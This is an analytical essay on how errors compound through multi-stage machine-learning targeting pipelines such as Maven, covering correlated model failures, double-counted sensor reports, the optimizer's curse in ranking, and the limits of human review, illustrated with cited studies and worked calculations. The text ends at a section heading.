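In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 11 pretrained networks that outline organs and growths in medical images. They left the networks unchanged, trained a small final layer on top of each, and counted roughly the worst third of all the outlines as failures. They then estimated how many independent models a group was equivalent to, using the formula M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ], where M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. For example, four models with a ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent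 models. Groups of four different networks were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent models on average, depending on the task.

Retraining each network in full for the task did not reliably help. When the task was to outline part of the optic nerve, retraining lowered the value of a group of four networks from 2.4 to about 1.7, perhaps because all four had learned from the same images. A contractor who adapts several pretrained networks to one set of launcher photographs could have the same problem.

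Some errors come more from the image than from the models. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found 823 images of skin lesions, some of them blurred, that five different networks all misclassified. When they shuffled each network's errors at random among the images, usually no more than three images ended up wrong for all five. Six experienced dermatologists also struggled with a sample of the difficult images, getting 30% right, compared with 66% for images that all the networks had classified correctly.

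A human reviewer who looks at the same picture as the model is not a fully independent check, although *LAION-C* (2025) found only modest overlap between the images that people and models get wrong.

Separate models don't always share this many mistakes. *FailBench* (2026) compares models that judge whether a robot has completed its task, and finds that they mostly err on different samples. Even so, combining the best three raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

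Running the same model again is a weak check on its first answer because it often repeats its mistakes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models had to follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

Shared errors also seem to persist more than private ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports tests in which researchers altered images that a model had already got wrong. On one set of images, the model repeated its wrong answer 61% of the time if most models from other families had given that answer too, and 27% of the time if few had. If the same pattern holds for detectors, the steady false alarms that pass the tracker's three-out-of-five rule are the ones that the classifier is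 most likely to accept.

Language models, such as the one in Maven, have the same problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If that holds, better models will make fewer mistakes but be less useful for checking each other.

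All of these figures come from civilian models, and the overlap in a fielded targeting system could be larger or smaller.

### One sighting, counted twice

Sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sources into one estimate, can make a single mistake look like agreement. Suppose an object's prior odds of being a launcher are 1 to 99, as in the survey area, and a drone team reports it as a launcher. Such a report is 20 times as likely if the object is a launcher as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 20). The report therefore raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%.

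Suppose the drone team sends its report to headquarters and to a neighbouring unit, which forwards it to headquarters under its own name. If the fusion software treats the two messages as separate sightings, it multiplies the odds by 20 again. The odds become 400 to 99, a probability of 80%, although nobody has looked at the object a second time. A third copy would raise the probability to 99%.

Double counting can also happen within a single video. Suppose a frame that seems to show a launcher has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios from ten such frames gives 1,024, which raises the probability of a launcher to 91%. But ten frames from the same half-second show the same shed roof under the same shadow. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula Choi and colleagues used, the ten frames provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent frames.

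Adding data feeds to a platform makes it harder to track which ones rely on the same observations. Central Command's version of Maven, for instance, had 179 data sources, but that number doesn't show how many separate observations lay behind them.

Software can also overstate the precision of a position when it treats a copied report as independent. If two independent reports each locate a truck with a typical error of 20 metres, averaging them reduces the error to about 14 metres. If one report is a copy of the other, the error remains 20 metres, but the software still calculates about 14.

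The obvious remedy is to record where every report came from and count each observation once. In a large network, where units pass on summaries of summaries, that may be impossible. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how far they depend on each other. Ordinary fusion adds up the information in both at full strength. Covariance intersection gives them weights that sum to one:

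P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

P₁ and P₂ are the covariances of the two estimates, which describe how uncertain each estimate is in each direction, and P is the covariance of the result. The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes the result as precise as possible. As long as P₁ and P₂ aren't too small for the actual errors in the estimates, P won't be too small for the error in the result, however strongly the two estimates depend on each other.

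For two copies of the 20-metre report, the method correctly gives 20 metres. It can still benefit from sources that complement each other. Suppose a camera locates the truck to within 5 metres sideways but only 50 metres in distance, and a radar does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined error is about 7 metres in each direction.

Covariance intersection discards useful information when the sources really are independent. Ordinary fusion would have narrowed the camera and radar estimate to 5 metres. The loss is more serious for identification. Giving each of the two launcher reports half weight in the same way produces a combined likelihood ratio of √20 × √20 = 20. The probability therefore stays at 17% whether the second report is a copy or a genuine second sighting. If it is genuine, the probability should be 80%, and the pipeline may miss a launcher that two sensors found independently.

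## What happens when a model works from another model's output?

The calculations so far assumed that each stage had a fixed accuracy. In the survey example, the classifier accepted 95% of the launchers it received, regardless of how well the detector had framed them. A real classifier's accuracy depends on its input images, which in a pipeline come from another model.

Developers often train a classifier on small images that people have cropped by hand, with one vehicle centred in each, then test it on similar images. In the field, the detector does the cropping. Its box may be two metres too far left and show the classifier only the back half of a launcher and a strip of road. A tight box can cut off the rocket tubes, and a loose one can include the bus parked alongside. Some boxes contain no vehicle at all, like the one around the shed roof. If most boxes have faults like these, the test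 score measures how well the classifier handles images that it rarely receives in the field.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) defines target recognition in radar images as two stages, detection and then classification. The field's main public benchmark, MSTAR, covers only classification. The US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released it in the 1990s. It consists of small radar images with a military vehicle at the centre of each, and modern networks name about 99% of the vehicles correctly.

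Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still picked the right vehicle type out of ten 73% of the time. Each type was evidently imaged on its own patch of ground, so a score of 99% can depend a good deal on the background.

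A classifier trained on images with one kind of background can do much worse on images with another. Using a newer set of radar images covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, Shaya trained a network on images from two plain settings. It classified 96.8% of new images from those settings correctly, but only 22.8% of images from three cluttered ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the cluttered settings to 30.8%, so the background had contributed to the errors but clearly wasn't the only cause. In a pipeline, the size of the detector's box determines how much background the classifier receives.

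### No label fits

If a classifier's list contains only targets, it gives every false alarm from the detector the nearest available label, as with the water tanker. The Lincoln Laboratory classifier could reject such patches, but some designs cannot.

*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a chain like this for crop insurance in Kenya. One model sorts photographs of maize into healthy and damaged. A second classifies the cause of the damage as drought or weeds, and has no label for a healthy crop. Missing real damage costs a farmer a payout, so the researchers favored recall in the first model. It passed on 98% of the damaged crops, along with 526 of the 955 healthy ones. The second model wrongly attributed damage to all 526, and blamed weeds in 90% of those cases.

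On damaged crops alone, the second model had an F1 score of 0.932 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1). The whole chain scored 0.767. The two figures cover different sets of labels, so the gap doesn't measure the loss exactly. But the second model did as well on the damaged crops that reached it as on all damaged crops, so the healthy crops that reached it must have caused the drop. Raising the first model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the chain's score to 0.821, but recall on damaged crops fell from 98% to 93%.

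Gaps in the training data can have the same effect as a missing label. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had training images of all 40 civilian vehicles, but for ten of them it had none from the downward radar angle used in the test. When the nearest angle it had for those ten was 45 degrees away, it misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the other thirty vehicles and identified only 9% correctly. A network trained without images of *any* vehicle from the test angle got 22% right on the same task.

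Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the angle itself as a clue. An image taken from that angle had always shown one of the thirty, so the network chose among them. It scored 69% on those thirty, so a tester who checked only them would conclude that it worked fairly well at that angle.

An early error can also send an object to the wrong model. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) describes a system that estimates a bird's size and then sends the image to a species classifier for that size. If the first step labels a large bird as small, the accuracy of the small-bird classifier hardly matters. A targeting pipeline that sorted vehicles into wheeled and tracked, then used a separate classifier for each group, would have the same weakness.

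### True boxes and predicted boxes

The most direct way to measure how a detector's mistakes affect the next model is an oracle run, in which engineers give that model correct bounding boxes and see how much better it does.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ATARS*, made the comparison with drone video of road junctions. A detector drew boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, and a second model worked out which movements were taking place, such as a car crossing from one road to another. The score was average precision, which summarizes precision across the whole range of thresholds:

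| Second-stage model | Detector's boxes | True boxes |
|---|---|---|
| ORN | 0.198 | 0.383 |
| ARG | 0.180 | 0.302 |

The two models scored 48% and 40% lower with the detector's boxes than with true boxes. The pedestrians were only a few pixels wide, and scores for groups of them stayed below 0.01 with either set of boxes. A model that analyzed the whole frame without a detector scored 0.456, higher than both models even when they had true boxes.

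Damage assessment from satellite images is closer to military work, and the results are mixed. The models in *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) compare pictures taken before and after a disaster. When the researchers shifted the second picture by a few tens of pixels, about the width of a building, performance dropped quickly unless the models had been trained on shifted images. It dropped far more for judging damage than for finding buildings.

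Wang, Zhao and colleagues got better results in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026). They gave their damage classifier building outlines drawn by another model, and it still reached F1 scores of 92% for a tornado and a wildfire. For a volcanic eruption it reached only 61%, lower than with reference outlines. In *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), a similar chain scored between 84% and 88% on three disasters.

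The 92% is surprising because the outlines were poor, with an average precision below 40%. This may be partly because a burnt-out house looks burnt out even in a badly drawn outline. Telling a launcher from a water tanker probably requires a more accurate one. The scoring may also have raised the figure, because Wang and colleagues built the test samples from the extracted outlines, so a building that the first model missed would not count against the classifier.

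Some studies deliberately leave out the detection stage. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) gives every model the same building outlines because it tests whether models judge a building by the state of its neighbours. It warns that its scores are not comparable with those on a public leaderboard that tests finding and classifying buildings together. A buyer comparing two vendors' scores would need to know whether each one included detection.

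A single model would not necessarily do better. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) compared one-stage and two-stage systems for wildlife cameras, trained on the same regional data. At unfamiliar sites, the two-stage system had substantially higher recall. Its detector had learned from millions of images from many projects, and its classifier only had to name an animal that the detector had already found.

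For Maven, no comparison between true and predicted boxes is public.

### How a numerical error grows

Stages also pass on numbers, such as a position, speed or distance. An error in a number can grow as later stages use that number, and there is a formula for the worst case.

Let ε be the largest error that a stage makes on correct input, and let L be the most by which it can magnify an error in its input. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) The error after stage n is then at most the stage's own error plus the magnified error from the stage before:

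eₙ ≤ εₙ + Lₙeₙ₋₁

Applying this rule all the way back to the first stage gives the general bound, which appears in Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), *Exactness at Inference*:

eₙ ≤ Σₖ εₖ Πⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ Lⱼ

In words, take each stage's own error, multiply it by the magnification of every later stage, and add up the results. Suppose three stages each have an error of 0.01 and a magnification of 2. The error is at most 0.01 after the first stage, 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.03 after the second, and 0.01 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.07 after the third. Three small errors have become one that is seven times as large as any of them. A longer chain, or a different magnification, changes the picture a lot:

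| Magnification per stage | Bound after 3 stages | Bound after 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0175 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 10.23 |

When stages magnify the errors they receive, early errors matter most. Of the total error of 0.07, the first stage contributes 0.04, the second 0.02 and the third 0.01, so halving the first stage's error helps four times as much as halving the third's. In *A Start To End Machine Learning Approach To Maximize Scientific Throughput*, Mishra, Seaberg and colleagues (2025) propose tracing uncertainty along a chain of models to find the ones that contribute most to the final uncertainty and improve those first. They work on an X-ray laser at SLAC, a US accelerator laboratory.

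The bound is often pessimistic because L has to cover the worst case. Suppose a drone's camera is five kilometres from a truck and the software has the camera's angle wrong by a tenth of a degree. The error on the ground is about 10 metres if the camera points 60 degrees below the horizon, and about 50 metres if it points 10 degrees below. The bound would use the larger magnification for every truck. It also ignores errors that cancel.

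Thresholds cause a more basic problem because they violate the bound's assumption that a small change in a stage's input can make only a proportionate change in its output. At a threshold of 0.5, a change in score from 0.499 to 0.501 decides whether a launcher goes forward. An even smaller change could do the same, so no finite L covers it. The same thing happens when a classifier passes on only its top label, because a small change in its input can switch the label from "launcher" to "bus" with no value in between.

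An error that lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.85 doesn't change what passes the threshold. Most small errors have no effect, but a few push a real target's score below the threshold, and the target is lost. To predict how many targets will be lost, engineers need to know how many real targets score close to the threshold, and they can't get that number from the formula. Being definite doesn't make a hard label more trustworthy. Rocha and colleagues point out that a model learns the boundary between two labels from its training data, and that boundary can be wrong on unfamiliar input.

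Hagbe and colleagues report that errors in their maize system added up without compounding. When they put noise into both models' images at once, the harm was almost exactly the sum of the harm from each alone. This result was close to inevitable because the second model works from the original photograph, not from anything the first model has altered, and for this test they scored it on every damaged crop, including those the first model would have held back.

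### A better first model, a worse system

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving an early stage can make later stages worse, even after engineers retrain them on the improved output. They call this a self-defeating improvement.

Wu and colleagues tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use, with two cameras side by side. The first model estimates disparity, meaning how far each point shifts between the left image and the right one. A simple formula turns disparity into distance, and two more models use the resulting 3D map to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers swapped in a better disparity model, which cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the car detector on its output. The car detector's average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

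The drop is small, but a second car detector also got worse, and both detectors got worse when the researchers scored them on a bird's-eye view. With perfect disparity, the first detector scored 68.06. Disparity errors had therefore lowered its score by about 28 points, so a better disparity model should have been able to improve it considerably.

To explain how it could fail to, Wu and colleagues split the second model's error into parts. Call its actual error ℓ₃. Let ℓ₂ be the lowest error that a model of the same type could reach using the first model's output, and ℓ₁ the lowest that a model of any type could reach using that output. Finally, ℓ₀ is the lowest error possible with no restriction on either model. Then

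ℓ₃ − ℓ₀ = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + (ℓ₃ − ℓ₂)

- The first bracket is the upstream error. It grows if the first model discards or distorts something that the second one needs.
- The second is the downstream approximation error. It grows if the second model is of too simple a type to exploit the output it receives.
- The third is the downstream estimation error. It grows if the second model has too few training examples to learn the best use of that output.

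An update can lower the first model's own error and still raise any of these. For example, a vehicle detector might get better at separating vehicles from buildings by treating all trucks alike. If the classifier works from the detector's internal description of each object, it can then no longer distinguish a launcher from a water tanker, so the upstream error has grown.

For the cars, upstream error was the likely cause. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so the same mistake in disparity produces a much larger distance error for distant objects. If the constant is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and a car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. Underestimating disparity by one pixel makes the near car appear about 26 centimetres too far away and the far car more than 4 metres too far.

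Wu and colleagues trained the old disparity model to minimize errors in distance, which favoured accuracy at far-away points, and the new one to minimize errors in disparity. Disparity error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. The average improved because of the nearby points, which mattered less to the car detector because most cars were fairly far away.

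The pedestrian detectors had a different problem. One detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though Wu and colleagues tested it only on people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate. The other's score barely changed, though it lost two points on the bird's-eye view. Both had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones looked noisier with the new model, which probably made it harder to learn the shape of a person.

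When the researchers trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the effect vanished and the new disparity model improved both detectors. But the detector that had worsened most only returned to about its original score, reaching 34.20 compared with 34.42 before either change.

When two models feed a third, improving one of them can also make the final answer worse. Wu and colleagues give an invented example in which the two models' mistakes offset each other and the third model has learned to exploit this, so correcting one of the two increases the final error. In another example, the improved model ends up giving the same answers as its partner, so the third model loses the extra information it used to get. A more accurate radar classifier could cause this loss in a targeting pipeline if its new answers merely duplicated the camera's.

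### Changing anything changes everything

Several years earlier, Google engineers had described the general problem, which they called entanglement, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). A learned model uses all its inputs together, so a change in one can alter how much weight the others should get. The engineers summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to settings and training data as well as inputs.

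Their most useful example for a targeting pipeline concerns confidence scores. Suppose a detector has always been overconfident, and operators have set the threshold at 0.5 because 90% of launchers score above it. The developer then corrects the scores so that they match how often the detector is right. Every launcher's score drops a little, and now only 80% clear the threshold, so the pipeline loses twice as many launchers at the first step even though the detector is better by any ordinary test. The ranking model was also trained on the old scores, so it still treats 0.7 as "probably nothing", although a detection scored 0.7 is now right 70% of the time.

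Patches make this worse. If the detector keeps mistaking shed roofs for vehicles, a team may train a small extra model to filter them out. This works and is quick to do, but the patch fits only one version of the detector. The next version may handle roofs well but misidentify shipping containers, while the patch still rejects the occasional launcher for no benefit. Sculley and colleagues warn that a stack of such corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

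A new version of a model can also fail on cases that the old one handled. If the old model gets 90 of 100 vehicles right and the new one 93, the new one may have gained seven but lost four that the old one got right. Later models in the chain, and people, may have been relying on correct results for those four. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* found that such problems arise even when the data haven't changed, because training involves chance.

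In Wu's experiment, the same team could retrain every model, but that may not be possible on a military platform with 21 or more suppliers. Training all the models together would use the later models' errors to correct the earlier ones, but this is often impractical when different companies own the models. The team that updates a detector may not know who uses its output. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's results from a shared file or log without its team's knowledge. A shared map that combines many sources is a likely place for this to happen, although there is no public evidence on whether it happens in Maven.

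The soldiers who had developers fix an algorithm that struggled in changing weather acted sensibly, but the fix also changed the input to the next step in the chain. The repaired algorithm could have scored higher even if that change made later results worse. Mishra and colleagues call for testing the entire chain before deployment, and the same reasoning applies to each update.

Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of the old output until someone has properly vetted the new version. But the frozen copy goes out of date, which in a war could mean running last month's detector against an enemy who has already changed camouflage.

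## What does ranking do to the errors it receives?

Earlier stages give the ranking model some objects whose scores are too high and others whose scores are too low. These errors may cancel out across the whole list, but not at the top, where an object can appear because it is important, because an error raised its score, or for both reasons. The top of the list therefore contains more than its share of overestimates.

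*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. In its simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have a typical error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. When the true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54, a figure originally reported as 0.22 and corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

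### How much of the top score is error?

Let v be an object's true priority relative to the list's average, with variance σ_v². The ranking model uses a score s = v + ε, where ε is an error independent of v, with mean zero and variance σ_ε². Both v and ε are normally distributed.

To find the average true priority of objects with a given score, look for a number b that makes the remainder v − bs uncorrelated with s. The covariance of v and s is σ_v², and the variance of s is σ_v² + σ_ε², so b has to be the first divided by the second. For normal quantities, uncorrelated also means independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. That leaves

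E[v | s] = s · σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_ε²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between objects. If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score on a list of 1,000 objects should average about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6, and that object's true priority should average half that, about 2.3.

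| Objects on the list | Expected top score | Expected true priority | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

So a pipeline that scores more objects with the same accuracy will overstate its top target by more.

The ranking is still useful. An object picked at random has an expected priority of zero, so 2.3 is a big improvement, although a perfect ranking would put an object with a priority of about 3.24 first. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choice can be good even when the estimate of its value is wrong. But in targeting, people may use the estimate as well as the order. Someone who weighs a target's importance against the risk to people nearby would be using an estimate that is, on average, twice what it should be.

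Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. When they picked the best of four versions on 16 test questions, its true lead over the average version was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. They also separate out errors that all the candidates share. In targeting, haze that lowers every object's score by the same amount does not change the ranking, so only errors that differ between objects can distort it.

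### Why do badly seen objects come out on top?

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 objects are close to the drone and 500 are far away. True priorities have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the scores have a typical error of 0.5 for near objects and 2 for far objects. The far objects' scores therefore spread twice as widely as the near objects' scores, and far objects take about 48 of the top 50 places. Those 50 objects have an average score of almost 4, but their average true priority is about 0.87.

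The far objects also fill the bottom of the list for the same reason, but nobody reads the bottom. *Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2013) describes this bias in large statistical rankings. Henderson and Newton add that ranking by statistical significance has the opposite bias, favoring whatever was easiest to measure.

### A truck called a launcher

A wrong label can change an object's rank much more than the small score errors discussed so far, because priority often depends on type. In air defence, *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) lists target type among the inputs for estimating how much damage a threat could do. Another published air defence design, *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009), uses a library with entries for types such as fighter, trainer and transport aircraft.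 If a classifier in such a system labels a trainer as a fighter, the ranking stage looks up the fighter's entry. Whether Maven's ranking depends on type in this way is not public.

If every object in the earlier survey of 10,000 that isn't a launcher is a truck, the detector flagged 95 launchers and 990 trucks. If the pipeline then ranks all 1,085 by the classifier's top label, each object labeled a launcher gets 100 points and each one labeled a truck gets 5.

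| What it is | Label | Number | Places on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Launcher | 90 | 1–140 |
| Truck | Launcher | 50 | 1–140 |
| Launcher | Truck | 5 | 141–1,085 |
| Truck | Truck | 940 | 141–1,085 |

The reviewers have time for only the first 50. If the order of the top 140 is unrelated to which labels are right, the first 50 contain 32 launchers and 18 trucks. The five launchers labelled as trucks rank around 600th on average, and nobody reviews them. Another 58 launchers have the right label but rank below the first 50, so the pipeline's recall drops from 90% to 32%. If the wrongly labelled trucks' scores spread twice as widely as the launchers', about 21 of those trucks make the list instead of 18.

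This also distorts what the developers learn. The reviewers can correct the labels on the 18 trucks, but their corrections will not include the five launchers. Retraining the classifier on those corrections alone could make it assign the launcher label less often and miss more launchers.

The closest measured parallel is a simulation of hospital X-ray reading by Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*. It compared a radiologist reading X-rays in order of arrival with one reading them in an order set by a model. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the most urgent finding, the model cut the average wait for a report from 80 minutes to 36. But the longest wait rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the model missed 18% of these cases and sent them to the back of the queue.

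Lowering the threshold so that the model missed only 5% raised the longest wait to 1,293 minutes, perhaps because more false alarms were ahead of the few missed cases. Capping the waiting time worked better. Moving any X-ray that had waited too long to the front cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 38.5 minutes.

The simulated hospital cleared its whole queue every day, so even a missed patient eventually got a report. Analysts may not clear a whole targeting queue, so they may never review a launcher ranked 600th.

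Ranking can also delay objects that no model is trained to detect. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modeled several AI triage tools sharing one queue of brain scans. The tools shortened waits for the conditions they were built to detect, but could substantially delay other urgent cases. Similarly, a new type of weapon with no label might wait behind every suspected launcher.

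### Where do the sensors look next?

A high rank can also lead to more sensor time on an object. This corrects a mistake if the new view shows distinguishing features that the old one missed. A truck carrying pipes may look like a launcher from the south but clearly be a truck from the east. Another hour of video from the south mostly repeats the mistake, and if the software counts repeated reports as new evidence, the truck moves further up the ranking.

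Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, simulated a robot that searches a building for text signs and can make a detour for a better view. One planning program accounted for how views from nearby spots tend to share errors, so it spread its looks apart. Another treated each view as independent and became overconfident. With two real signs and two lookalikes, the first program reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.72, against 0.54 and 0.43 for the second. The programs differed in other ways too, and in a simpler test with one sign and one lookalike their precision was 0.24 and 0.20, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

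Objects that rank too low have a different problem, because they don't get the second look that might correct the error. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that if better results attract more sampling, the recorded averages come out too low. Their smallest example can be applied to a drone watching two vehicles, if each look at either one has a 50% chance of suggesting a launcher. The drone looks at each vehicle once, then looks again at whichever seemed more like a launcher. The recorded rate for each vehicle will average 44% instead of 50%, because the third look tends to dilute a lucky first reading, while an unlucky one often stays as it is.

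Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, applied the idea to people and organizations. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even if poorly rated options still get some looks, but fewer.

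The same thing can happen to whole areas. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two districts each day and is more likely to choose the one where more crimes have already been found. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer ends up going only to the second. In a simulation with figures from Oakland, the model ended up sending all patrols to the busier of two districts, though a split that matched the true rates would have sent 56.7% there. Reports from residents, which in the model didn't depend on where the police went, reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

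Drones that return to wherever they found launchers could fall into this loop, and false alarms would make it worse. The two-model chain nominates about 50 ordinary objects in every 10,000, so even flights over an area with no launchers would produce finds that send drones back. Ensign and colleagues propose discounting finds from heavily visited places. If 90% of flights go to one valley, the software ignores 90% of the finds there. But this remedy assumes that finds reflect what is really there, which false alarms do not. No public evidence shows whether Maven's rankings steer its sensors.

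### Shrinking the scores

The usual correction for the optimizer's curse is to apply the formula to every score before anyone uses it, which pulls each score toward the average. The top object's score on the list of 1,000 then falls from 4.6 to 2.3. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". If every score is equally noisy, the adjustment changes the scores but not their order.

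When the noise is unequal, shrinkage also changes the order. The formula in *SAGE* (2026), which concerns prompts for language models, barely changes a precise measurement but moves a very noisy one nearly to the average. In the example of near and far objects, near scores keep 80% of their value and far scores keep 20%. The top 50 then contains about 48 near objects instead of 48 far ones, and its average true priority rises from 0.87 to 1.58. An object with a lower raw score can therefore belong higher in the ranking, as *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) also finds.

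However, half of the truly important objects are far away, and shrinkage has removed nearly all of those from the list. That is reasonable for a strike list, because nobody knows enough about them yet, but it could be wrong for a list of objects to look at again, since another look can change a score most where it is least certain. Nie and colleagues found less severe underestimation with a sampling rule that gives extra credit to little-explored options than with one that always chooses the option with the highest average. Using one ranked list for both strikes and collection is probably a mistake.

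A related fix for wrong labels is to rank by expected value instead of by the top label. The truck in the opening example scored 0.55 for launcher, 0.35 for cargo truck and 0.10 for bus. If a launcher is worth 100 points, a cargo truck 5 and a bus none, the truck's expected value is about 57. If a small error changed the scores to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the expected value would drop to about 46. If the ranking used only the top label, the same error would reduce the truck's value from 100 points to 5.

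The result depends heavily on the value the commander gives a bus. At a value of zero, an attack on a bus counts as a wasted missile. If the commander sets the value at −1,000, the truck's expected value becomes −43, and it ranks below every vehicle that is certainly a cargo truck.

In one of Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, the winners' measured lead was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced that error to 0.6 points. But over whole runs, more careful rules for accepting changes, including one that used shrinkage, did no better than keeping the best scorer. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to estimate the winner's value or to choose well.

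Shrinkage also requires an assumption about how true priorities vary. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the results are sensitive to this assumption. Software that assumes a normal distribution can push a genuine outlier far down the list, as *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) shows, and in targeting that outlier could be the most important object.

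None of these corrections is possible if the ranking model receives only the word "launcher". It needs several things that pipelines often throw away:

- The classifier's score for every label.
- How noisy those scores are for this object, which depends on things like its size in pixels, the weather and the number of separate looks. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) assumes that the noise level of each item is known.
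- An estimate of the base rate in the area.
- A record of how often the sensors have looked there.

The base rate can matter more to the ranking than anything in the image. Suppose the drone surveys both the area with 100 launchers and the one with 10. The pipeline nominates about 140 objects in the first area, of which 65% are launchers, and 59 in the second, of which 15% are. If the ranking model treats all nominations alike, the top 50 contain about 25 launchers. If it ranks the first area's nominations above the second's, the top 50 contain 32.

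The label scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the objects scored at 0.9 for launcher are launchers. Developers would have to check this on the objects that the detector passes on, including lookalikes. A classifier that is well calibrated in the first area will be overconfident in the second unless someone adjusts its scores for the lower base rate.

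## How many errors does human review remove?

A human reviewer is one more stage of the pipeline, with misses and false alarms like any other. In the survey of 10,000 objects, the two models nominated 90 launchers and, once their mistakes overlapped, 198 other objects. Suppose a reviewer has time for all 288 and approves every real launcher. The precision of the approved list then depends on how many of the false nominations the reviewer rejects:

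| False nominations rejected | False nominations left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 198 | 31% |
| 30% | 139 | 39% |
| 80% | 40 | 69% |
| 95% | 10 | 90% |

These rejection rates are assumptions. An analyst who studies the footage and reaches a verdict before seeing the model's label might reject 80% of the false nominations, while one who sees the word "launcher" first and then looks for a reason to disagree might reject 30%. Even on the list the first analyst approves, three objects in ten are not launchers. To reach a precision of 95%, a reviewer would have to reject almost 98% of the false nominations.

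The table also overstates how much review helps, because reviewers reject some real targets. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the false nominations and 20% of the launchers approves 72 launchers and 40 other objects. Precision is then 65%, and the pipeline's recall drops from 90% to 72%.

### What the reviewer sees

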